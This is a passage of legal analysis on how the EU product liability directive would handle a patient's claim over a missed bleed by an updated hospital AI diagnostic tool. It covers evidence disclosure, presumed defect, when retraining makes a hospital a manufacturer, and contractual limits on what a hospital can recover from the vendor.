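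If the woman's hospital were in the EU and had installed the tool after that date, the vendor could not escape liability by arguing that the original version was safe. She could ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the update. If the technology's complexity still made her case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she showed that they were likely. The vendor could then rebut the presumption.

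A missed bleed would not prove a defect by itself, since nobody is entitled to expect a tool to find every bleed. The fall in sensitivity and the successful rerun on the old version would be much better evidence. If the hospital had bought the tool in 2025, the 1985 directive might apply instead, unless the update changed the tool so substantially that it counted as a new product.

The directive would generally make the hospital liable only if it acted as a manufacturer, either by building its own tool or by substantially modifying a vendor's tool outside the vendor's control and putting it back into service. Local retraining might therefore make a hospital strictly liable, which is a drawback because retraining can make a tool safer for local patients. If the hospital only used the tool, the woman would have to bring a separate claim under national law over the overnight wait.

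The directive prevents a vendor from limiting by contract what it owes an injured patient. It does not give a hospital the same protection, so if a hospital had compensated the woman first, its license might still limit its recovery from the vendor to $60,000.
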